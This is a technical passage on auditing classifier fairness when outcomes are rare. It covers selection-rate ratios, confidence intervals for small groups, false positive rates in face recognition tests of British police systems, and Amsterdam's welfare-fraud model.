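One of Narla's models predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers on the platform Lending Club. It flagged borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.8 times as often as those in the highest quarter, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.36, below the four-fifths threshold. The reported gaps imply flag rates of roughly 3.7% for the lowest quarter and 1.3% for the highest. If "selected" means not flagged, the ratio is 96.3 / 98.7, or 0.98, and the same model passes. Under that definition, any model that flags 20% or less of every group passes.

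The common rule that a difference below 0.1 is acceptable has a similar weakness. The difference was 0.024 in the Lending Club data and 0.009 in a data set of farm loans. In the farm loan data, the model flagged about 2% of borrowers, but it flagged partnerships only 0.65 times as often as corporations. Narla classifies both data sets as near-fair because the differences are small, which is hard to reconcile with the ratios.

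A model can also satisfy the four-fifths rule by flagging far more people. Narla adjusted decision thresholds to equalize selection rates, and the Lending Club ratio fell from 2.8 to 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the share who defaulted. For farm loans, the ratio went from 0.65 to 1.04, but selection rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, even though only 5% of those loans defaulted.

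The adjustment was also set to maximize balanced accuracy, which favors flagging more people when the outcome is rare, so some of the increase may come from that goal and not from the parity requirement. Either way, the adjustment would have looked successful judged by the ratio alone, even though low-income borrowers had become far more likely to be flagged.

### Real differences in base rates

The four-fifths rule is hardest to justify when a rare outcome really is more common in one group. In the example where groups C and D share a TPR of 40% and a PPV of 50%, the model flags 160 people in C and 80 in D because the outcome is twice as common in C. The ratio of 0.5 fails the rule, although the model performs equally well in both groups.

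Suppose the model's owner flags 120 people in each group instead. If half the flags are still correct in both, the model finds 60 of the 200 cases in C (a TPR of 30%) and 60 of the 100 cases in D (60%). If the model still finds 40% of the cases in each group, 80 of the 120 flags are correct in C but only 40 of the 120 in D. Parity therefore moves flags away from the group where they would find more cases. This might be defensible if the recorded difference is an error, for instance because doctors diagnose one group less often, but not if it reflects real need.

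Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, regarded demographic parity as a questionable fairness target because these disorders are more common among women from racial and ethnic minorities. They used the demographic parity gap to check whether their models reproduced this known difference, rather than aiming for a gap of zero.

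The study covered 19,430 patients who gave birth at a Los Angeles hospital. To avoid the bias in recorded diagnoses, Wong and colleagues predicted the results of the depression questionnaires that the hospital routinely gives after delivery. A fairly low score was enough to count as positive, so the outcome was not rare.

Wong and colleagues' models flagged minority patients more often than non-Hispanic white patients, by 24 percentage points on average, and missed fewer of their cases, with a false negative rate 18 points lower. After the researchers applied the reweighting method of Kamiran and Calders, the selection-rate gap shrank to 2 points, and the false negative rate became 2 points higher for minority patients. Reweighting greatly improved demographic parity, but Wong and colleagues warn that it may perpetuate bias against the patients whose depression is most often missed.

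The original models got the direction of the difference right but seem to have exaggerated its size. Minority patients had 1.47 times the odds of a positive result on one questionnaire and 1.38 times the odds on the other. At any prevalence, an odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a difference in prevalence of at most 10 percentage points, yet the selection rates differed by 24. This comparison is rough because the 24 points are an average over several minority groups of different sizes. Similarly, low-income borrowers defaulted 1.44 times as often as high-income borrowers, but the Lending Club model flagged them 2.8 times as often.

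Some exaggeration is normal with a strict threshold, because groups often differ more at the top of the risk scale than on average. The opposite result, which Camp's conditions rule out, is more worrying. In the kidney disease study, end-stage disease was 1.75 times as common among Asian patients as among white patients, but the reported error rates imply that the model flagged about 3% of Asian patients and 4% of white patients. The selection rates differ by only about one percentage point, and their ratio of roughly 0.7 is not extreme, so the problem is clear only when they are compared with prevalence.

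A team can make this comparison before it knows its own patients' outcomes if it has a good estimate of prevalence from elsewhere. But if that estimate comes from diagnoses, and doctors miss more cases in one group, a biased model may match the estimate perfectly.

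## How few positive cases make the estimates uncertain

The TPR most directly measures whose cases a model misses, but when the outcome is rare, auditors have to estimate it from very few people. The pancreatic cancer study, for example, included 21 Asian and Pacific Islander patients with cancer.

### Standard errors and detectable gaps

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. For a TPR, it is approximately:

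standard error = √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of cases]

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Suppose a group has 2,000 members and a base rate of 1%, so 20 have the outcome, and the model finds 10 of them. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so the TPR of 50% is uncertain by about 22 points either way. The same formula works for the FPR, with the number of people without the outcome as the denominator. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,980 people, that rate is uncertain by only 0.4 points.

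The standard error of the difference between two groups' TPRs is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. In the worked example at the strict threshold, each group had 100 positive cases and the TPRs differed by 20 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 8 to 32 points.

Before an audit, it helps to know how many cases it would take to detect a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that the interval for the gap would exclude zero in 80% of samples. To distinguish a TPR of 50% from one of 40%, they need:

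cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power. At a base rate of 1%, finding 385 positive cases requires testing about 38,500 people in each group. At 0.15%, the base rate in the UMass suicide-attempt study, it requires about 257,000.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, turn this calculation around to find the smallest gap that an audit is likely to detect:

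minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √[2 × TPR × (1 − TPR) / cases in the smaller group]

For TPRs near 50%, the two formulas give these approximate results:

| Cases per group | People per group at a 1% base rate | Uncertainty of one TPR | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | ±22 points | 44 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 385 | 38,500 | ±5 points | 10 points |
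| 1,000 | 100,000 | ±3 points | 6 points |

The minimum detectable gap is calculated as if both groups had as few cases as the smaller one. If the smaller group has 20 cases, even an unlimited number in the larger group would lower the minimum only from 44 to 31 percentage points.

Roy and colleagues tested their audit on synthetic data for 16 diseases, none of them rare. For each of 15 characteristics, such as age or income, they took the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable gap was about 33 points, so they do not conclude that the model serves all ages equally well. This minimum seems too high, however, because seven of the 12 characteristics whose average gap fell below it had significant gaps for every disease. Some of these may have been FPR gaps, which are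 estimated from more people.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation that covers only TPR gaps. The model had a TPR of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in several smaller groups. A statistical test detected this 15-point gap in 98% of the groups with about 204 cases, 45% of those with about 34 and 11% of those with about six. The test also reported a gap in 7% of groups that had none, so with about six cases it detected a large real gap only slightly more often than it reported one that didn't exist.

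### What zero hits can rule out

The standard error formula gives zero when a model finds none or all of a group's positive cases, which wrongly implies that the estimate is certain. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a test based on this kind of formula flagged every gap that a more reliable test did, plus another 41 to 57 out of about 1,500 comparisons.

A better calculation uses the probability that a model with a true TPR of T misses all n positive cases in a sample, which is (1 − T)ⁿ. If this probability is below 5% for some value of T, detecting none of the cases rules out that value with 95% confidence.

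- Zero hits in one case rule out only TPRs above 95%. A model that normally finds 80% of cases would still miss a single case one time in five.
- Zero hits in 12 cases rule out TPRs above 22%. If the model finds 80% of cases in another group, this is strong evidence of a gap.
- Ruling out TPRs above 5% takes zero hits in 59 cases.

One UMass test set contained a single suicide attempt among Black patients and the other contained 12, so a sensitivity of zero would mean one missed attempt in the first set and 12 in the second.

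Comparisons of selection rates are similarly limited when flags are rare. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before any disparity against it can be statistically significant. If a model selects 10% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, even if the model selects none of them. By the same reasoning, if a program flags only 0.1% of people, a group with no flags needs about 3,700 members before the disparity is significant.

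### Ratios built on a few false positives

An FPR has a large denominator, so its difference between groups is usually precise in percentage points. The ratio is a different matter, because its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of false positives. If FPRs are low, the 95% interval for the ratio is approximately:

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/FP_A + 1/FP_B))

In the worked example at the strict threshold, group A had 30 false positives and group B had 20, out of 9,900 people without the outcome in each group. The ratio of their FPRs is 1.5, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.6. Because the interval includes 1, we cannot tell which group has the higher FPR, even with nearly 20,000 people without the outcome. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 with 80% power would take four times as many people, which would give about 120 false positives in A and 80 in B. With four false positives in one group and two in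 the other, the ratio of 2 would have an interval from 0.4 to 11. If one group has none, the ratio is zero or undefined.

In the demonstration by Smith and colleagues, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 5 points (interval 2 to 8), and their ratio was 2.67 (interval 1.4 to 5.1). The comparison of missed deaths in the same test data was much less precise. The false negative rate was 24 points lower for women, with an interval from 9 to 39 points.

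### Brzezinski's 553 million combinations

In the most systematic study of how fairness metrics behave with few positives, Brzezinski and colleagues generated every possible set of counts for 56 people. They calculated six metrics for each set and compared how the values were distributed when 2, 14, 28, 42 or 54 people were positive.

Demographic parity difference changed least as the share of positives varied. It could take many values at every share, and its chance of being exactly zero stayed almost constant. Accuracy equality, the difference between groups in the share of correct predictions, followed the same pattern.

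Equal opportunity difference could take only a few distinct values when there were few positive cases. If each group has one positive case, each true positive rate is either 0% or 100%, so the difference can only be −100, 0 or 100 points. A difference of exactly zero, which looks like perfect fairness, became more likely. If one group has no positive cases, the metric is undefined. Differences in false positive rate had the same problems when few people lacked the outcome, and differences in predictive values were the least stable of all.

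Brzezinski and colleagues then trained real classifiers on 1,100-person subsets of Adult, a census data set used to predict which people earn more than $50,000 a year. In one series of subsets, half the people were women, and the share of high earners ranged from 1% to 99%. The team split each subset into training and test data 50 times and compared six types of classifier. Equal opportunity difference fluctuated widely when high earners were few, while demographic parity difference and accuracy equality were much steadier. The researchers conclude that these two metrics can be considered the "most reliable for imbalanced datasets".

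This design cannot separate the effect of a low base rate from the effect of having few cases, because the total number of people was fixed. The subsets with 1% high earners contained 11 of them, which leaves about four in the test data, or two of each sex. In a group of 100,000 people, the same base rate would give 1,000 cases and 1,001 possible values of the TPR. The TPR loses resolution because there are few cases, so a large enough data set avoids the problem even if the outcome is rare.

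The analysis of all combinations also assumes that each one is equally likely. Brzezinski and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but prefer it because it covers every possible result without favoring any kind of classifier. For given numbers of people with and without the outcome, a model is then as likely to find none of the cases as it is to find half of them or all of them. Every possible number of false alarms is also equally likely, so the average FPR is 50%. The analysis also treats the two groups' results as unrelated, although the same model produces both.

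These assumptions affect which metric seems more likely to signal perfect fairness. Take two groups of 2,000 people with 20 cases each:

| Chance of exact equality between the groups | All combinations equally likely | True TPR of 50% and FPR of 0.1% in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| TPRs | 4.8% | 13% |
| FPRs | 0.05% | 21% |

If all combinations are equally likely, the groups' TPRs match far more often than their FPRs. When a strict threshold keeps FPRs low, the FPRs match more often, because each group has only about two false positives and the counts are often equal. Whether or not all combinations are equally likely, a TPR based on few positive cases is imprecise because its standard error is large.

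### Stability and relevance

A metric is useful for an audit when a real problem changes it by a large amount compared with the noise. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a metric, because one that always returned zero would be perfectly stable.

Suppose the model finds 70% of the 20 cases in one group of 2,000 and 30% of the 20 cases in another. It has the same FPR in both and flags about 10% of each group.

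| | Gap caused by the missed cases | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 40 points | 14 points | 2.8 |
| Selection rate | 0.4 points | 0.95 points | 0.4 |

An auditor has a good chance of noticing the problem with the unstable metric and almost none with the stable one.

Some of the stability in the Adult experiment may also have come from the models flagging very few people. In the subsets with 1% high earners, logistic regression found only about 4% of the high earners and random forest about 3%. If these models flagged almost nobody in either group, the difference in selection rates had to be close to zero.

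*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) also found noisy estimates, in models that predict people's occupations. In small samples, the gap in TPR between men and women sometimes changed sign from one sample to the next. A simpler gap, apparently the one in selection rates, varied less, and the paper recommends it for small data sets. That recommendation has the same weakness, because a steadier metric is useful only if it reflects the harm in question.

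In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) evaluated a hospital readmission model on samples of 5,000 diabetes admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. They found clear evidence that selection rates and FPRs differed between groups, but no clear evidence that false negative rates did. Because the intervals for the false negative rates were so wide, Herlihy and colleagues consider the data inconclusive and explicitly reject the conclusion that the model performs equally well for everyone.

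### Why the largest gap is usually too large

With many groups, auditors often report the highest rate minus the lowest. Chance makes this number too large on average, because it compares the group with the luckiest sample to the group with the unluckiest. Suppose a model has a true TPR of 50% in every group, and each group has 20 cases. The average gap between the highest and lowest measured TPR would be about:

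| Number of groups | Average largest gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 points |
| 5 | 26 points |
| 10 | 34 points |
| 20 | 42 points |

Even with two groups the average is above zero, because the largest gap has no sign. A signed difference would average zero.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to summarize differences among groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. All six were too high on average in simulations that divided 5,000 people into five to 150 groups. Dividing the same people into more groups increased the error because each group was smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats language groups less equally than age groups only because the data include more languages than age groups.

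The variance is the easiest of the six to correct:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

In the example with equal TPRs, the two terms on the right are equal on average, so the corrected variance is about zero. Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero.

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around the corrected variance. The auditor draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the metric for each. The original data already contain chance differences between groups, and resampling adds more, so the usual correction is too small. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, 95% intervals based on either the ordinary or the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the usual correction from the variance in each bootstrap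 sample, to account for both sources of noise. Their intervals contained the true value in 93% to over 99% of simulations, depending on whether the groups differed in size and performance.

They applied this method to a model trained on the Adult data, comparing five racial groups and eight age groups, some of them very small. The intervals showed clear differences in TPR by race and by age with the ordinary variance, but both included zero with the double correction.

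*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a different way to keep noise out of a summary. For each group, it counts only the part of the gap that chance could not explain. If the interval for the gap runs from 8 to 32 points, the group contributes 8, and if the interval includes zero, the group contributes nothing. The average over all groups is rarely too high, but it can leave out a serious gap in a small group.

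### Intervals for small groups

The simplest remedy is to publish an interval with every gap. Smith and colleagues' software calculates bootstrap intervals for both differences and ratios between two groups. For selection rates, Ferrara and colleagues use a standard formula only if the group and everyone outside it each include at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that also works for small groups.

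A confidence interval for a true positive rate (TPR) must be calculated from the number of positive cases, not the size of the whole group. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) tests a model that predicts which cancer patients will die within 180 days. The paper reports a TPR ratio of 0.99 between Asian and white patients, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.01. Calculating the interval from the 373 deaths among Asian patients and 2,268 among white patients gives a wider range, from about 0.92 to 1.06. The published interval matches the result of using all 4,112 Asian and 22,580 white patients.

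This apparent error doesn't change their conclusion, because both intervals lie well within their chosen acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25. It would matter much more for a rarer outcome. At a base rate of 1%, using whole groups would make the interval about ten times too narrow.

Testing many groups can also produce false findings. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the model treats them all equally, on average one will still appear to differ. Roy and colleagues adjust their tests for the number of comparisons, which reduces these errors but makes real gaps harder to detect.

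### Finding or borrowing more data

Auditors can collect more cases by combining data from several periods. The REACH VET comparison covered five months, during which legal-involved veterans had an average of 178 suicide attempts or deaths a month. If these events are independent, an auditor could estimate their TPR of 28% to within about 7 percentage points from one month of data and about 3 from all five. The comparison also had more cases because it counted attempts as well as deaths.

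Combining periods works only if the model, the threshold and the patients stay roughly the same. A group with 20 cases a year would need about 19 years to reach 385. Combining small groups into an "other" category also produces more cases, but it can hide large differences between those groups.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It keeps a separate estimate for each group but moves it toward the overall average, and moves it further if the group has fewer cases. In one version that Herlihy and colleagues tested, the estimate is:

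estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured rate − average)

Here σ is the group's standard error and τ is the typical spread of the true rates between groups. Suppose the average TPR is 50%, τ is 10 points, and the model finds 30% of the positive cases in one group. The group's estimate moves from 30% to 41% if it has 20 positive cases, but only to 31% if it has 400.

Herlihy and colleagues compared several such methods on the diabetes data, where almost half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. They took the true values from the full set of 73,988 admissions. Three methods that pull estimates together were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups. One of these, their own, also accounts for what groups have in common, such as age or sex. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

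Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but not for every group. If a model serves one small group unusually badly, it makes that group look closer to normal, so the unadjusted rate and the number of cases are worth publishing too.

### Minimum counts and "cannot tell"

Many audits leave out groups below a minimum size. Ganta and colleagues excluded the 42 Native American patients in the test data, nine of whom died. A TPR based on nine deaths would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so it could not support a conclusion. But if a report omits the group, readers may not realize that the model's performance for it is unknown.

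For TPRs, the minimum should apply to positive cases instead of people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 100 records before it compares selection rates, and also at least 30 positives and 30 negatives before it compares error rates. A TPR of 50% based on 30 positives still has a margin of error of 18 percentage points either way. One of the paper's comparisons used 31 hospital readmissions from only 24 patients. Repeated visits by the same person add less information than visits by different people, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 31 different patients. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that, in data on young offenders, estimates were often too uncertain to support any conclusion about fairness, even after small groups had been removed.

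A better rule allows three verdicts. An auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 10 points, and compares it with the whole interval. The gap is acceptable if the interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 points, and too large if it lies entirely above 10 or entirely below −10. If the interval includes 10 or −10, the auditor cannot tell whether the gap is acceptable.

For example, suppose the TPRs are 50% and 45%. With 100 positive cases in each group, the confidence interval for the gap runs from −9 to 19 points, which is too wide to tell whether the gap is within the limit. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the gap is statistically significant but within the limit.

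*Same Model, Different People* marks a pass-or-fail verdict as unsettled if the interval contains the limit. In one set of tests, changing the numerical settings used to run the same models changed six of 17 unsettled verdicts but none of 43 settled ones. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) takes a similar approach to comparing two algorithms. If no conclusion is highly probable, it treats the result as a sign that the evaluation needs more data.

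If more data are not available, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking for other kinds of evidence. Auditors can examine which features the model uses, how the decision procedure works and how group membership might affect the outcome. They might find, for example, that the model relies on a test that members of a small group rarely receive, even if the group has too few cases to measure the effect on the TPR.

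## When false positive rates still matter

A flag that leads to an investigation, a denial or an arrest can seriously harm people who do not have the outcome, and equal opportunity difference leaves those people out of the calculation.

Even a very low FPR can affect many people. Suppose groups A and B from the worked example had 10 million members each instead of 10,000. At the strict threshold, the FPR difference would still be 0.1 percentage points, but the model would wrongly flag 30,000 people in A and 20,000 in B.

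### Four ways to compare false alarms

An auditor can divide those false alarms by several different totals.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| FPR (per person without the outcome) | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.10 points | 1.5 |
| False alarms per head of the group | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.10 points | 1.5 |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that are false) | 43% | 50% | −7 points | 0.86 |

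The FPR difference measures how much more likely an innocent person in A is to get a false alarm, which is one extra chance in a thousand. The ratio measures how unequal the risk is between groups, and the count is the number of people who get false alarms. Counts also depend on group size, so a large group can have more false alarms even if each member's risk is lower.

The number of false positives per person is almost the same as the false positive rate when the outcome is rare, but the two can differ a lot when it is common. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times that for white defendants, but Black defendants had only about 1.5 times as many false positives per person, because a larger share of them reoffended.

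The per-head figure is also easy to obtain. An organization that investigates everyone its model flags learns how many flags were false. When the outcome is rare, dividing the number of false flags in a group by the group's size gives a good estimate of the FPR. Estimating the TPR would require searching for missed cases among millions of unflagged people.

The false discovery rate (one minus the PPV) ranks the groups in the opposite order. A flag is more likely to be wrong in B, even though innocent people are more likely to be flagged in A. The false discovery rate is the right metric for deciding how far to trust a flag, and the FPR is the right one for measuring how often innocent people come under suspicion.

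### Why the share of false flags depends on prevalence

Two groups can have very different false discovery rates even if a test has the same error rates in both. Suppose a test finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Groups J and K each have 100,000 members, with base rates of 2% and 0.2%.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 2,000 | 200 |
| True positives | 1,600 | 160 |
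| False positives | 980 | 998 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |
| False discovery rate | 38% | 86% |

The two groups have almost the same number of false alarms because nearly everybody in both is free of the outcome. K has only a tenth as many true positives, so most of its flags are wrong. An auditor who compared only false discovery rates might conclude that the test is biased against K, although a person without the outcome has the same 1% chance of a false alarm in either group.

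The gap still matters in practice because an investigator who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will wrongly suspect a much larger share of the flagged people in K. Lowering K's false discovery rate to 38% without missing more cases would require a better test, one that cut K's false positives from 998 to 98. A stricter threshold for K could also reduce false positives, but the test would miss more of K's cases.

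False discovery rates close to 100% can also obscure large relative differences between groups. If the rates are 98% and 99%, one group's flags are correct twice as often as the other's. For models with a PPV of 1% or 2%, comparing the PPVs as a ratio is clearer.

### Face recognition

Face recognition systems report a match when the similarity score between a face image and a stored image passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people. It can lead to someone being evicted from a shop or wrongfully detained, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its examples is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches.

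Missed matches are harder to judge. A suspect whom the system fails to recognize benefits from the error, according to the slides, while society loses if that person is guilty. A low TPR for one group is therefore not clearly unfair to the people the system misses.

In face recognition tests published in 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST compares algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person, setting each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. Differences in percentage points look negligible at such low rates, so NIST also reports ratios, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's.

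Even a very low false match rate can produce many errors when a system searches a database, because each search makes many comparisons. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that large ratios can describe very small risks, which is fair for a single comparison, such as unlocking a phone. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but only 0.1% for Black women. If a system compared one photo with 10,000 other people at those rates, it would produce about ten false matches for a Black woman and one for a white man.

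Ratios from database searches also depend on how many people from each group are in the database. With one algorithm in NIST's slides, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A woman has more chances of being falsely matched when the database contains more women from her region. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size would lower the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. This rough estimate suggests that the risks for East Asian and West African women differ much less than the original ratios imply.

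### Two tests of British police systems

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database for suspects. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. In the second set of searches, any match above the threshold was a false positive.

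| Threshold | FPR, Black | FPR, white | Difference | Ratio | TPR, Black | TPR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4.4 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 9.9 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | about 140 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | undefined | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 points | undefined | 86.9% | 91.3% |

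Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 increased the ratio from 4.4 to about 140 but cut false positives among Black volunteers by almost nine tenths. Someone who looked only at the ratio would think the change had made the system far worse for Black volunteers. *Biometric Update's NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a related concern at NIST that an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another can look worse than one that is less accurate for both. The ratio of 140 is also very imprecise, because the standard error of the false positive rate among white volunteers is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that only one white volunteer had a false positive.

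Broad racial categories hid another large gap. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

A false match harms someone in the database by putting them on a list of possible suspects, and that person may belong to a different group from the person in the search photo. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted how often each group appeared as the best false match at a threshold of 0.70. The database had about equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. When the search photos were balanced in the same way, 37% of these matches were Black women and 4% were white men. After the laboratory reweighted the searches to reflect who the police arrest, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. The mix of people the police search for can therefore affect who comes under suspicion more than the algorithm's unequal error rates do.

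One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if it produces no false positives. At 0.90, the system meets that criterion for the FPR, although its TPR ranged from 87% for Black volunteers to 98% for Asian volunteers. The system could still produce false positives in use. Even if all 3,914 test searches were independent, the true FPR could be as high as 0.08%. The real database is also far larger than the test version, with more than 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office.

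Police also have reasons to prefer lenient settings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers a different use, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Here a false match harms the passer-by, whom an officer may stop. The laboratory considers false alerts generally more harmful to the people concerned than missed identifications. Volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff almost 4,000 times, and the laboratory compared the footage with 180,000 images of other people.

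At a threshold of 45, the FPR was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for white volunteers. At 55, a setting that some police deployments have used, the whole test produced seven false alerts, six of which involved Black volunteers. The differences between groups at that threshold were not statistically significant, and the laboratory classed the system as equitable there, but it noted that seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference.

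Those seven alerts came from only three people. The reported rates imply that one Black woman triggered five of them, on about half of her ten walks. An average FPR can hide much higher rates for a few people. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist could be stopped repeatedly on the same route to work, even if the average risk per walk is tiny.

The laboratory's criteria also include an absolute limit. A significant difference between groups is a concern if the worst-affected group's FPR exceeds 1 in 1,000, a level taken from police guidance. At a threshold of 45, the laboratory expects an FPR for Black women of about 1 in 200 with a watchlist of 18,000 people, which exceeds the limit, and about 1 in 2,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, which is within it. The ratio between groups is the same in both cases.

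Such a limit protects individuals from high risk but can still allow many false alerts. According to POST, live systems scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 4,600 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police reported far fewer in 2024–25, when 10 of its 2,077 alerts were false, an FPR of 0.0003% and a false discovery rate of 0.5%.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

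Amsterdam tried to equalize false alarms across groups in its Smart Check model, which predicted which welfare applications deserved further investigation. Investigators could ask applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, so even an investigation that found nothing could be distressing. The journalism organization Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and documentation, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data.

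The model used 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background. The results for the original version nevertheless differed by citizenship:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| False alarms per applicant | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

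The outcome was common in these data. The rates imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation, which is why the FPR ratio is so much higher than the per-head ratio. Non-Dutch applicants had more false alarms by either measure, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

The city chose to equalize false alarms per applicant to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. To correct the model, it reweighted the training data by nationality and by whether an application had deserved investigation. In a test on past applications, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones before reweighting. Reweighting nearly eliminated that gap but widened the gap in false discovery rates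 and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out full equality on several metrics at once, but better data or a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it calls trade-offs between metrics mathematically guaranteed.

In a mid-2023 pilot, the city used the reweighted model to screen all incoming applications. The direction of the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be than men. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project.

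Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess false alarms to a threshold that was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A higher threshold could have reduced the false alarms, but the reversal is harder to explain. The pilot lasted only a few months, so chance may have contributed, and the mix of applicants may also have changed. Equal false alarm rates in test data did not ensure equal rates in use.

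The labels were another weakness because they came from caseworkers' subjective judgments about which applications deserved investigation. If caseworkers were too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's false alarms would have counted as correct flags, and the measured FPR would have been too low for the group that suffered most from the error. The City of Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists several safeguards, including a human check of each flag before a full investigation. Such checks can limit the harm of a false alarm, but they do not make the labels more reliable.

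### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, although Amsterdam treated them that way. Long holds that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of error, and that the decision threshold sets this weight. If errors do equal harm in both groups, fairness requires the same threshold for both and scores that mean the same thing in each. Equalizing false positive rates between groups with different base rates would usually require different thresholds, so a decision-maker would have to detain one person and release another who is equally likely to reoffend.

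Long illustrates this with a teacher who grades two class sections. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

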